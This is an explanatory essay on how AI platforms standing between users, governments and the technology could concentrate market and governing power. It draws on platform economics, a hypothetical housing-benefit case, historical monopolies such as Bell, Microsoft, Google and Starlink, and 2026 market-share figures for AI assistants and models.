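# How AI platforms that stand between users, governments and the technology can concentrate power

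## What does it mean for an AI platform to stand between people, governments and a technology?

An AI platform is a company's AI service through which people reach information, software, sellers or public services. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They became popular as programs that answer typed questions, and their companies have since released AI agents, which plan and take actions, such as buying goods or filing forms, with little human input. Each service runs on an AI model, the trained program that produces the answers. The same company often also sells access to its model to businesses and government offices, so it can serve both a citizen and the office that decides the citizen's case.

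Economists and political philosophers have long studied companies in similar positions, such as payment-card networks, telephone operators and search engines. Most of the terms these scholars use also apply to AI.

### Supplying a technology and mediating its use

An intermediary is a party through which two or more others deal with each other or reach a technology, and it stays involved in every later use, whereas a supplier's involvement ends with the sale. A firm that sells filing cabinets to a housing office has no say in which files later go into them. If the office instead keeps its files in a company's online service, the company can change the price, features or conditions of use next month, and the change affects even files stored years ago.

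Companies offer most leading AI models in the second way. The model runs on machines that the company or its cloud partner controls, and every request passes through them. Open-weight models come closer to a sale, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them without the maker's permission for each use, though the licence may still carry conditions. The distinction is therefore one of degree, and it depends on who keeps control afterwards. *Platforms and Two-Sided Markets*, an online marketing text, reports that the economists Hagiu and Wright similarly distinguished resellers from platforms by who retains the control rights.

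No contract can list every future case, and economists call the authority to decide the unlisted ones residual control. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies this idea to a person who lets an AI agent work inside her online account. The platform can forbid her to do through an agent what she may do by hand. In the paper's model, once she and the agent's maker have spent money adapting the agent to the platform, the platform can threaten to block the agent and demand a share of the gains. She and the maker foresee this, so they invest less to begin with.

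### How intermediaries differ

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) sorts intermediaries along three dimensions, each a matter of degree. The first is whether an intermediary represents one principal (the person or body it serves) or acts as a go-between for several. The second is whether it advances a principal's interests, its own, or a third party's. The third is how far it constitutes the relationship by determining what the parties can and cannot do within it.

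The lawyer below is their example of a representative, and they describe today's digital platforms in general as "constitutive, self-interested go-betweens". The remaining entries apply their scheme.

| Intermediary | Representative or go-between? | Whose interests? | How far does it determine what is possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Representative of one client | The client's, in return for a fee | Partly: the lawyer frames the case, within the law and the client's instructions |
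| Telephone line | Go-between | The operator earns from the call but has no stake in what the callers agree | Hardly at all: any words can pass |
| Search engine | Go-between for searchers, websites and advertisers | Largely its owner's, through advertising | Heavily: the ranking affects which websites people find |
| AI assistant | Either, depending on who controls it | The user's, the company's or a mixture | Very heavily: it composes the answer and can decline the request |

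An AI assistant resembles a representative in that it takes instructions from one person and works on that person's task, but the company that runs it sets its rules and may also earn money from the sellers on the other side. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish platform agents, which a platform company controls and designs to serve the company's interests, from agent advocates, which are controlled by their users and serve only them. They treat the two as ends of a continuum and expect the first generation of successful agents to fall near the platform end. This forecast is based on incentives (existing customers, billions already invested) and has not yet been tested by measurement. An assistant funded by subscriptions has less reason to favour sellers than one funded by advertising, even if the same company runs both.

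On the third dimension, AI seems to go further than its predecessors. In *Lecture I*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) observes that people can do most things in the physical world unless someone stops them, whereas in software they can do only what the designers have made possible. AI companies restrict users further when they train a model to follow written principles and decline some requests. Lazar argues that the real target of this training, usually described as a way of governing the model, is the user, who loses an option. Few people would miss being able to get bomb-making instructions, and his objection is mostly about who decides what the model declines, and by what procedure.

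### The layers of the industry

An AI assistant is near the end of a long supply chain. Chipmakers supply cloud companies, which rent computing power to model developers, whose models power assistants, agents and applications built by other firms. A firm is upstream of its customers and downstream of its suppliers. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, traced these links through news reports, press releases and company blogs. After filtering, their network contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They point out that an upstream organisation's conduct affects everyone downstream, including the final users.

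Many firms occupy several layers at once. Google rents out cloud computing, develops the Gemini models and runs a search engine. There can also be several intermediaries between a user and a model. Cen and colleagues found that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, and that IBM rented OpenAI's models when its clients' applications needed a larger one. An employee of one of those clients may depend on OpenAI's decisions without ever dealing with OpenAI. The map of these links is incomplete because private deals leave no public trace and the search began from 36 large model providers. It shows that one firm depends on another more clearly than it shows how much.

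Market concentration is one sign of which layer holds the power. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Use of the leading models scored about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, while advanced chip packaging scored 8,100 and the machines that print the most advanced chips scored 10,000.

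These figures may understate the power of the assistant layer, which looks the least worrying by this measure. Akimitsu acknowledges economists' warning that concentration alone does not establish market power. Low concentration does not rule it out either, because an index of market shares doesn't measure how hard it is for a given user to leave. The layers also confer different abilities. The maker of chip-printing machines could cut off the whole industry by withholding them, but it has no ready way to shape an assistant's answer to a tenant's question because it never handles the question.

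### Some platform economics

The economics of platforms starts from the fact that they serve more than one group of customers. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) gives the standard definition. A market is two-sided if the number of transactions changes when the platform shifts part of its charge from buyers to sellers, or the reverse, while keeping the total charge per transaction constant. If only the total matters, the market is one-sided. American Express, for instance, charges the shop for a card payment and the cardholder nothing. A shopping assistant that collects $2 per purchase might attract far more business by charging the seller the full amount than by charging each side $1. A low price to users is therefore weak evidence that a service serves their interests.

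Four more terms describe why customers gather on a platform and stay there:

- A network effect makes a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. It can also run between groups: players buy the console that has games, and developers write games for the console that has players.
- A switching cost is what a user loses or must spend in order to change supplier. Kapoor and colleagues expect it to be high for assistants that have learned about their users over years.
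- Lock-in is the state in which switching costs keep a user with a supplier even though a better one exists.
- Self-preferencing is a platform's favouring of its own products over those of rivals that depend on it, as when an assistant recommends its owner's payment service ahead of the others.

### Market power and governing power

All of this concerns market power, which is power over prices and rivals. Someone has governing power when they can make and enforce rules that others must follow, whether or not they are a government. Lazar compares a platform blocking an upload that infringes copyright with a platform showing a user a targeted advertisement. Both exert power over the user, but only the block enforces a rule. By this test, an AI company governs when it applies its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its model.

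Software can also govern by making an action impossible, which law mostly cannot do. When users of Meta's virtual world groped one another's avatars, Meta built a boundary around each avatar so that nobody could come close enough, rather than banning the behaviour and punishing offenders. Lazar points out that a legislature has to publish its laws, because people cannot obey a rule they have never heard of, while a software designer can impose a rule that nobody notices. Lazar adds that people can break a bad law openly and invite others to join them, which is much harder once the designer has removed the option.

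A company can have governing power even if it has little market power. A small AI assistant company with many rivals still sets rules for its users, though they can leave more easily. Lazar argues that the freedom to leave does not give the company a right to govern, because having a choice among badly run services does not make any of them legitimate. That seems right about authority, but how easily users can leave still greatly affects how much damage a company can do. Market power and governing power are therefore more dangerous together than separately.

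Platform power can grow in three ways, which Lazar defines separately:

- Degree is how much is at stake for the people affected, individually and added together. Losing an email account is bad, and losing a home is worse.
- Scope is the range of people's choices that the platform governs. It widens when an assistant that used to draft letters also handles shopping, banking and medical appointments.
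- Concentration is the ratio of the people subject to the power to the people who control it. This differs from the concentration of a market: a company with a tenth of all users may still answer to one chief executive.

Kapoor and colleagues predict that platform agents will raise all three. In 2024, Lazar judged that such intermediaries were still clearly less powerful than states, and he thought it as much a mistake to exaggerate their power as to play it down.

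### One housing-benefit claim

Suppose a resident asks an AI assistant whether she qualifies for a housing benefit, and the housing office uses the same company's model to assess her claim. Researchers have built and tested several parts of this hypothetical case. The company's choices affect the outcome at nine points.

1. Through its usage policy and training, the company decides whether the assistant discusses her eligibility or only refers her to an official website.
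2. It decides which sources the assistant consults. *PeerCoPilot* (2025), which describes an assistant for behavioural-health organisations, warns that relying on the model GPT-4 for benefit eligibility can produce outdated or incorrect information.
3. It influences what the assistant asks her. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) presents a test in which an agent questions a person and then predicts eligibility, in as few turns as possible. Brevity is convenient, but an agent that never asks about a loan from her brother may get the answer wrong.
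4. It shapes what the assistant suggests next, which might be an application, a free advice centre or a paid service that has a deal with the company.
5. If she wants the assistant to file the claim for her, the company decides whether it offers that function.
6. On the other side of the desk, the company's usage policy determines whether officials may use the model for benefit decisions at all, and its terms affect what they pay and how suddenly they could lose access.
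7. The model's training affects how it interprets her documents, including whether it treats the brother's loan as income.
8. The company can replace the model with a new version that treats the loan differently, while the law stays the same.
9. If the office uses the model to draft a refusal and she asks the assistant to explain it, the two may share the same mistake, and she loses a chance to discover it.

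The office's model stands between her and the office when it questions her or writes to her. If officials only consulted its analysis and then dealt with her themselves, Lazar would not call it an intermediary between her and the office. The company stands between the office and the technology in both cases.

The office can keep a good deal of control. *PeerCoPilot* had GPT-4 extract only facts such as age, income and savings, then passed these to formulas that people had written from the official rules. An office that did the same would give the model far less influence at the seventh and eighth points. Decisions made by people also have problems. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) records complaints about SNAP, the US food-benefit programme: vague refusals, calculations that applicants could not check, and caseworkers who disagreed about whether a loan from a relative counts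 as income. It suggests that language models could explain such decisions better, so the resident might well be better off with the company involved.

A mistake or a deliberate choice affects more people when it is built into an AI platform. A caseworker who misunderstands the rule on loans misjudges only her own files, but if a company's model gets the rule wrong, the error may affect every office that relies on the model and every resident who asks the assistant, even if nobody at the company intends any harm.

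The larger claim about AI platforms is that a company in this position could use it to gain governing power over citizens, businesses and eventually governments, leading to a catastrophic concentration of power. For that to happen, users would have to find the platform hard to leave, and the company would have to use its position to set rules well beyond its own product. Governments would have to depend on the company too heavily to restrain it, and courts, rivals and the company's own staff would have to fail as checks. The housing office in the example can still decline the contract, and the resident can still telephone a caseworker. The risk depends largely on whether those remain practical choices for most offices and people.

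## How did earlier platform monopolies turn supply into control?

Customers can find it hard to refuse a supplier long before refusing becomes impossible. This happened with telephones, desktop software, web search, smartphones and satellite internet. In each case a company supplied something people wanted, and its position then let it decide matters beyond the product, such as which gadgets a household could plug in or how a health ministry could design an app.

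### The Bell System's ban on attachments

For most of the twentieth century the Bell System, the group of companies owned by American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), ran the large majority of US telephone lines and the main long-distance network. It also owned the factories that made the telephones, which subscribers rented. Bell took no interest in what callers said, but its tariff, the schedule of prices and conditions it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbade customers to attach any device that the telephone company had not supplied. A filed tariff bound customers much as a regulation would, so Bell could in effect make legal rules about the equipment people used in their own homes.

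The ban covered even the Hush-A-Phone, a cup with no electrical parts that clipped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and in 1955 the FCC sided with Bell, accepting that the cup made speech harder to understand at the other end. A federal appeals court reversed that decision in 1956. The judges noted that a subscriber could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and held that people may use their telephones in ways that benefit them and do not harm the public.

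Bell read the ruling narrowly and went on forbidding devices that linked its lines to other communication systems. Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold about 3,500 such devices, called Carterfones, between 1959 and 1966. The user placed an ordinary handset in the Carterfone's cradle, which passed the sound to a two-way radio, so that someone on an oilfield could talk to a caller. In 1968 the FCC found that the Carterfone did no harm and struck down the tariff that banned it. Bell then required customers to rent a protective unit from it before they connected anyone else's equipment. During the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with technical standards, and any manufacturer could register a device that met them. Answering machines and modems from many companies followed.

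Bell's safety argument had some merit, since a badly built device could put a dangerous voltage on the line. The FCC still let Bell exclude devices that caused actual harm, but it would no longer accept a ban that covered harmless devices and left Bell to judge what was harmful.

The Department of Justice sued over a wider complaint in 1974, alleging that Bell used its local monopolies to hold back rivals in long-distance calls and equipment. Under a 1982 settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984, 35 years after the complaint about the plastic cup.

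### Microsoft, Windows and Netscape

By the mid-1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers with Intel-compatible chips. A network effect between customers and software developers protected Windows, and Netscape's web browser, Navigator, threatened to weaken that protection. Navigator ran on several operating systems and offered developers its own programming interfaces, so in time they might write programs for the browser without caring which operating system it ran on. Lawyers in the antitrust case against Microsoft called this kind of software "middleware".

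A gatekeeper is a firm that controls a route to users that other firms cannot easily do without. According to Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, Microsoft controlled the operating system, recognised that the browser would be the next such route, and set out to destroy Netscape, which made a rival browser.

Microsoft mostly tried to control what a new computer's owner would see first. Its licences stopped PC makers from removing the icon for its browser, Internet Explorer, or changing the start-up sequence to promote a rival. It gave internet providers a place on the Windows desktop if they steered their subscribers to Internet Explorer. It also threatened to stop developing its Office software for Apple's computers, and Apple made Internet Explorer its default browser. Anyone could still download Navigator, a rival browser, but this was slow over a telephone line. Navigator's share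 of use fell from about 80% early in 1996 to roughly half by the summer of 1998. Some of that fall was due to ordinary competition, because Internet Explorer had improved and Microsoft gave it away.

The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998. A trial judge ordered the company split in two, but in 2001 the appeals court cancelled the break-up while upholding the central finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. The eventual decree freed PC makers to promote rival software and made Microsoft disclose technical information that other companies needed to make their products work with Windows. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the Google case recounts that the judge who wrote the decree extended those disclosures to server software. The trial had been about browsers, but she reasoned that servers had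 become the newest platform threat to Windows.

By the time the decree expired in 2011, people increasingly reached the web through phones, where Microsoft had little presence. Many observers credit the case with leaving room for companies such as Google to grow. That is plausible, though nobody can know what Microsoft would have done without it.

### Google Search and the price of being the default

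Google offers web search for free and earns its money from ads beside the results. By 2020 it received nearly 90% of US search queries and nearly 95% of those on mobile devices, while Microsoft's Bing, in second place, received 6%. These findings come from the trial court's 2024 ruling, as cited in the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). The brief is the government's argument, but it gives a page reference for each finding.

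Most people use whichever search engine their browser or phone came with. About half of US search queries went through defaults that Google had secured by contract, and another 20% through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded. In 2021 Google paid browser companies, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion under these contracts, almost four times all its other search-related costs combined. It paid Apple $20 billion in 2022.

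From 2005, Google's payments to Apple depended on exclusivity in Safari, Apple's browser. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be allowed to choose another default and still keep its share of the revenue, but Google refused. Google licensed its app store free of charge to makers of phones that run Android, its operating system, but required them to put its search box on the home screen and preinstall Chrome. Separate revenue-sharing agreements barred Samsung, Motorola and the main carriers from preinstalling rival search services. These companies could decline to sign, but the court found that no rational company would give up that much money.

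Search engines also improve by recording which results users click and how soon they come back to try another. Better results attract more users, and Google could spend the extra advertising revenue from their queries on the next round of default contracts. Google trained one ranking signal on 13 months of user data, an amount that would have taken Microsoft more than 17 years to collect. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60% of queries by itself. It closed within four years, partly because it could not get efficient distribution.

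Google's position in search also gave it control over advertising prices and helped keep potential competitors out. It raised the price of text advertisements, often by 5% to 15% at a time, without considering what competitors charged. The court found that Google's payments to Apple gave Apple a reason not to launch its own search engine. Venture capitalists also avoided investing in search.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. Google argued, and argues again on appeal, that it offered the best product at the best price and that a contract is not exclusive if it lets a partner deal with rivals. Mehta accepted that Google's contracts with partners were not the only reason for its dominance but found that they had contributed significantly. Both sides can cite the testimony of Eddy Cue, a senior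 Apple executive, who said that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers. Google's search engine was good partly because of data that the contracts had brought in, so it is very hard to say what market share Google would have had without them.

### What the court ordered, and what it said of AI

Mehta set out the remedies in September 2025, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) put them into effect for six years. Google may still pay to be the default, but it may not demand exclusivity, and each default agreement must end within a year. It must give qualified competitors some of the data behind its search index and ranking models at marginal cost, but it doesn't have to share its algorithms. It must also license its search results to them for five years. In the first year, a competitor may use those results for up to 40% of its US queries.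 The cap then declines so that competitors have to build their own search technology.

The judge refused much of what the government wanted. He let Google keep Chrome and Android, did not require it to show users a screen for choosing a search engine, and found no legal or factual basis for a ban on self-preferencing.

Generative AI had hardly come up in the first trial. At the remedies hearing, the first witness presented it as a competitive threat to search, and Cue testified that searches in Safari had declined for the first time in 22 years. Mehta therefore addressed AI in two parts of the judgment. Google may not require phone makers to preinstall Gemini, or to leave out rivals such as ChatGPT or Claude, as a condition of its app-store licence or payments. AI companies that plan to compete with search engines may also qualify for the data and the licensed results. Google objected that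 these products lay outside the markets in which the court had found it liable. Mehta relied on the Microsoft decree's treatment of servers and wrote that Google could not be allowed to extend its dominance in search to AI.

The judge did not assume that better technology alone would dislodge a default. Microsoft had built AI into Bing and believed it had closed the quality gap on desktop computers, but no new distributor had made Bing its default and, as far as he knew, Bing's market share had not grown.

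The most contested remedy Mehta refused was a ban on Google's payments to distributors. He acknowledged that distributors would have an incentive to stay with Google because it could pay more, but he feared that a ban would hurt phone makers and browser companies, some of them severely. The Department of Justice argues in its cross-appeal that he weighed those harms too early. In its view, the law requires a court to ask first whether a remedy without the ban would restore competition, and allows it to consider side effects only when choosing among remedies that would work.

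Google has also appealed, contending that Apple chose its search engine "fair and square", as the headline of MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) puts it. The remedies formally took effect on 3 February 2026, but the terms for sharing data were still unsettled in May. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that Mehta declined that month to suspend the data and licensing orders during the appeal because they were months from operating anyway. By 30 October he was voicing concern about the delay, according to Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026).

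In mid-November, the technical committee that oversees the remedies told the judge that AI companies could receive Google's search results while Google blocked "grounding" (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). Grounding means feeding search results to a model so that it bases its answer on them, so a block would presumably prevent much of what AI companies want the results for. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). More than six years after the government sued, Google's competitors have yet to see most of the benefit of the remedies.

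### Apple, Google and the contact-tracing apps

Governments depended on a platform in the spring of 2020, when many wanted a smartphone app that would warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The obvious method was to have phones exchange short-range Bluetooth signals and record which other phones had been nearby. Apple's operating system restricted an app's use of Bluetooth while the phone was locked or the user was in another app. Those limits protected privacy and battery life but crippled contact-tracing apps, which have to keep working while the phone is locked and in a pocket.

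In May 2020 Apple and Google, whose systems ran on nearly all the world's smartphones, jointly released an exposure-notification system that let official apps use Bluetooth in the background on certain conditions. Only public health authorities could use the system, people had to opt in, and an app that used it could not collect location data. Phones broadcast random codes that changed every few minutes and stored the codes they received. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, other phones downloaded the keys used to generate that person's codes and checked for a match themselves, so the health authority never received a list of who had met whom.

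Some epidemiologists wanted the central list because it could have shown them how the disease was spreading and let them adjust who received a warning. Hundreds of academics signed a public letter against such lists, fearing that governments would later use them for surveillance. Democratic governments disagreed about whether to keep a central list, but two companies had in practice made the decision for anyone who wanted an app that worked well on an iPhone.

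Britain first tried a centralised app that did not use the Apple-Google system. The National Health Service trialled it on the Isle of Wight in May, but in testing it detected about 75% of nearby Android phones and only 4% of iPhones. The government abandoned it in June and launched an app on the Apple-Google system in England and Wales in September. Apple and Google continued to enforce their conditions after the launch, and in April 2021 they blocked an update that would have asked people who tested positive to upload a list of the pubs and shops where they had checked in.

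Germany also began with a centralised plan but dropped it in late April 2020, after the academics criticised it and Apple refused to relax its restrictions. Its app, built on the companies' system, came out in June and was downloaded more than six million times in about a day. Because the academics and Apple both pushed against the centralised plan, the change cannot be attributed to Apple's conditions alone.

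France's digital minister, Cédric O, publicly asked Apple to lift the Bluetooth limits. Apple did not, and France released a centralised app anyway. In the first three weeks, 1.9 million people downloaded the app and it sent 14 warnings. Low infection rates that month and distrust of the app probably contributed to that result, along with Apple's restrictions. France relaunched the app in October 2020, still with a centralised design, and it later became widely used, partly because it carried people's vaccination certificates. A determined government could therefore refuse the companies' terms, but its app would work less well on iPhones. The companies' control over this area of policy faded when governments closed their apps as the pandemic eased.

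### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is the satellite-internet service of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. In February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for help, and SpaceX switched on the service there within hours. Ukrainian forces came to rely on it to communicate and operate drones, and no other network could have replaced it at that scale.

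Some of what followed is not seriously disputed. Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to the area around Crimea, where Ukraine planned to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. He has confirmed the refusal, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. An opinion piece in The Jakarta Post cites the refusal as a dramatic example of the risk of entrusting sensitive state functions to technology billionaires. In February 2023, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said publicly that the company had acted to limit the use of Starlink for controlling drones.

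Other reports are contested. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage near Crimea during the attack. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been active, though the Ukrainians had thought it was. In July 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown in September 2022 during Ukraine's counter-offensive in the Kherson region, and that troops had lost contact as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Soldiers described outages at the front that autumn, but SpaceX also restricted coverage to keep Russian forces from using the service, and advancing troops may have moved beyond the permitted area.

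A private supplier decided where a state at war could use a military communication system, for reasons that concerned the war itself. These facts are undisputed, and they are enough for the comparison with AI. A 2023 Pentagon contract made the arrangement for part of the service more formal. European governments have looked for substitutes, but the largest has far fewer satellites.

### The East India Company

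Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda compares AI companies to a much older monopoly, the British East India Company, in *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (ThePrint, 2026). The company began as a chartered trading firm and came to govern much of India, with courts, a coinage, the right to collect Bengal's taxes from 1765 and an army of some 260,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's own. Mukunda concedes that no AI company has anything like that army, and none can levy a tax either. This difference matters more than his column allows, because soldiers and tax rights let the company rule people who had never chosen to deal with it, while an AI company has no such means of keeping power if its customers leave. His parallel is stronger on political influence. In the 1770s nearly a quarter of the House of Commons held the company's stock or were paid by it, which Mukunda compares with the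 more than $29 million that AI billionaires spent on one congressional primary in New York. DT Next's *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* notes that Britain took decades to rein in the company. Common Dreams' *Break up big tech* reports that the historian William Dalrymple draws a similar lesson about big technology firms, and thinks governments still have the tools to break up such power but lack the nerve to use them. The comparison is a useful warning about delay and bought legislators, but it is a weak guide to how an AI company would come to govern.

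### How far the comparison carries over to AI

| Case | What the firm supplied | Its position | What it controlled beyond supply | What ended or limited the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell System | Telephone service | Owned most US lines and the telephones on them | Which devices customers could attach | Court ruling in 1956, FCC decision in 1968, technical standards, break-up in 1984 |
| Microsoft | Windows | Ran on over 90% of Intel-compatible PCs | Which browser PC makers and internet providers promoted | Ruling in 2001, decree until 2011, the move to mobile |
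| Google Search | Web search | Nearly 90% of US queries | Rivals' access to users and data; the price of text advertisements | Ruling in 2024 and remedies in 2025; appeals pending |
| Exposure notification | Phone operating systems | Two firms covered nearly all smartphones | How governments could design contact-tracing apps | Governments could refuse, at a cost; the pandemic eased |
| Starlink | Satellite internet | No substitute at comparable scale | Where and for what Ukraine's forces could use it | Pentagon contract; partial alternatives |

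These five cases are notorious, which makes them a biased sample. Many companies have held a default position or a popular interface without controlling much else. The cases show that such a position can lead to wider control, and how, but five are too few to show how often it does.

Defaults are the best documented of those means, and the Google ruling applies the lesson directly to AI assistants. People kept a preset search engine even though changing it is free and takes a minute, and switching assistants is likely to be harder. But most of ChatGPT's early users sought it out because it did something new, even though it didn't come preinstalled on anything. Defaults therefore seem to protect incumbents better against similar products than against new kinds of product.

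Control of an interface works almost the same way in AI as it did for earlier monopolies. An AI agent that cannot read a user's calendar or open a shop's checkout is shut out much as the Carterfone was when AT&T barred it from the telephone network, and the owner of the other system will often have a partly valid privacy or safety reason for blocking the agent. AI companies can be the ones seeking access or the ones controlling it. OpenAI needs access to phones and messaging services that other firms control, as Meta's exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp has shown, while smaller developers need access to OpenAI's models.

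Starlink is the closest precedent for a government's dependence on an AI company, because SpaceX kept running the service and could change its terms during a war. A supplier's power over a customer depends largely on how quickly the customer could replace it, so a ministry that drafts letters with an AI model is far less exposed than an army that steers drones by satellite.

An AI supplier can discriminate between uses more finely than the supplier in any of the five earlier cases. Bell could forbid a class of device, and SpaceX could restrict service by area. An AI model interprets each request, so it can help with one housing appeal and decline the next because of its apparent purpose, without anyone at the company looking at either. Bell never had this kind of control over phone conversations. But the control is less reliable than a tariff, because a trained model sometimes refuses what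 its maker would allow or allows what its maker forbids.

Competition among models is the strongest reason to doubt the analogy at present. Google had nearly nine-tenths of US searches, and no AI company has a comparable share of the use of leading models. An office that dislikes one company's terms can try another's, or run an open-weight model itself. But the contact-tracing apps suggest that having a choice of suppliers is not always enough. Apple and Google were fierce competitors, yet health ministries could not avoid their conditions by choosing between them, because both had adopted the same ones. If the main AI companies adopted similar usage policies, through shared caution or pressure from the same government, competition would still help with prices but would do little to help customers avoid those policies.

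States can also coerce the supplier. A regulator opened up Bell's network, a court is trying to open up Google's, and the EU now imposes duties on gatekeeper platforms in advance. The Pentagon has pressed the AI company Anthropic far more directly, in a dispute over military use of its models. But this power belongs mainly to the state where the company is based. Ukraine had no legal hold over SpaceX. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink to press Ukraine for a minerals deal, which Musk denied. A country that rents its AI from abroad may also lose the service because a foreign government pressures the supplier.

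## Is one AI platform becoming dominant, and what would lock it in?

ChatGPT is the most used AI assistant in the world by every major count, but estimates of its share in 2026 range from about 45% to 81%. Its maker, OpenAI, has no comparable lead in model quality. Whether one platform is becoming dominant therefore depends on the layer of the industry: the assistants people use, the models underneath them, the AI that businesses buy, or the cloud computing that most AI runs on.

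### Consumer assistants

The most detailed figures come from Similarweb, a company that estimates traffic to websites. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's monthly report, uses them to divide web visits among seven large assistants. In October 2026 ChatGPT had 56.6%, Google's Gemini 24.7%, Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, DeepSeek 3.5%, Grok 1.9%, Perplexity 0.8% and Microsoft's Copilot 0.7%. Adding up the squares of these shares gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index:

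56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² + 3.5² + 1.9² + 0.8² + 0.7² ≈ 3,968

Squaring the shares gives the largest firm extra weight. Gemini gets a little under half as many visits as ChatGPT but adds less than a fifth as much to the index. The total, 3,968, is more than twice the official threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, and more than three times Akimitsu's score for use of the leading models. It is only a rough indication, because it is based on visits rather than sales and a court would first have to decide which products belong in the market.

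ChatGPT's share of these visits fell from 78% in July 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026 before recovering slightly. Its own traffic stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits a month, while traffic to Gemini and Claude grew.

However, most people use assistants on their phones, and web figures leave out the apps. Three other firms have tried to include them. Fortune (2026) gives app shares from Apptopia, and The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* gives shares from Sensor Tower that match its counts of monthly users. The marketing agency Graphite added app sessions to web visits, and the Russian news report *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) gives the results.

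| What the firm counted | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web visits (Similarweb) | October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Apps, and assistants inside other products |
| Monthly users (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | How often each person uses the assistant |
| App share (Apptopia) | Early 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | – | Use through websites |
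| Web visits plus app sessions (Graphite) | July to September 2026 | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | Desktop apps |

ChatGPT's users open it more often, which explains part of the gap between 46% and 81%. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 they averaged more than 100 sessions a month on their phones, against about 50 for Gemini's users. But by Sensor Tower's figures, ChatGPT has only about 1.7 users for every Gemini user, so twice as many sessions each would give a ratio of roughly 3 to 1, far below Graphite's 16 to 1. Search Engine Journal's *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* attributes Graphite's decision to drop an earlier comparison between AI and search engines to a probable undercount of searches in Google's Android app. Graphite's 81% is therefore better treated as the top of a wide range than as the best estimate.

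The companies' own totals are also hard to compare because they cover different periods. OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, while Google said in July that the Gemini app had 950 million monthly users. A monthly figure includes people who open the app only once a month, most of whom a weekly figure would miss. The shares in the table also exclude the AI answers that Google puts at the top of its search results, which Graphite found in 62% of US searches. Counting those answers as an assistant would make Google's position look much stronger.

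World averages also hide national differences, which matter if the worry is power over a particular government. Among the seven assistants, Gemini was slightly ahead of ChatGPT in Italy in September 2026, and DeepSeek had 73% of visits in China, although the count leaves out domestic assistants that are larger than DeepSeek. Even a platform with a large share of the market does not yet reach a large share of the public. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of 37 countries by the OECD's AI team, estimates that an average of 28% of the population visited the website of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in January 2026, up from 18% a year earlier.

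### Models

The lead in AI model capability changes hands quickly. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, took the lead. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

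The seven-week figure overstates how quickly the lead passed between companies, because a company's new model often replaced its own earlier one at the top. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Globaia, using the same index, counts 12 changes between companies since GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is still several a year.

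Open-weight models limit what the leaders can demand. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models lag the leading model by four months on average. For each day from January to late May, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which that day's leading model was not significantly better. The average gap rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

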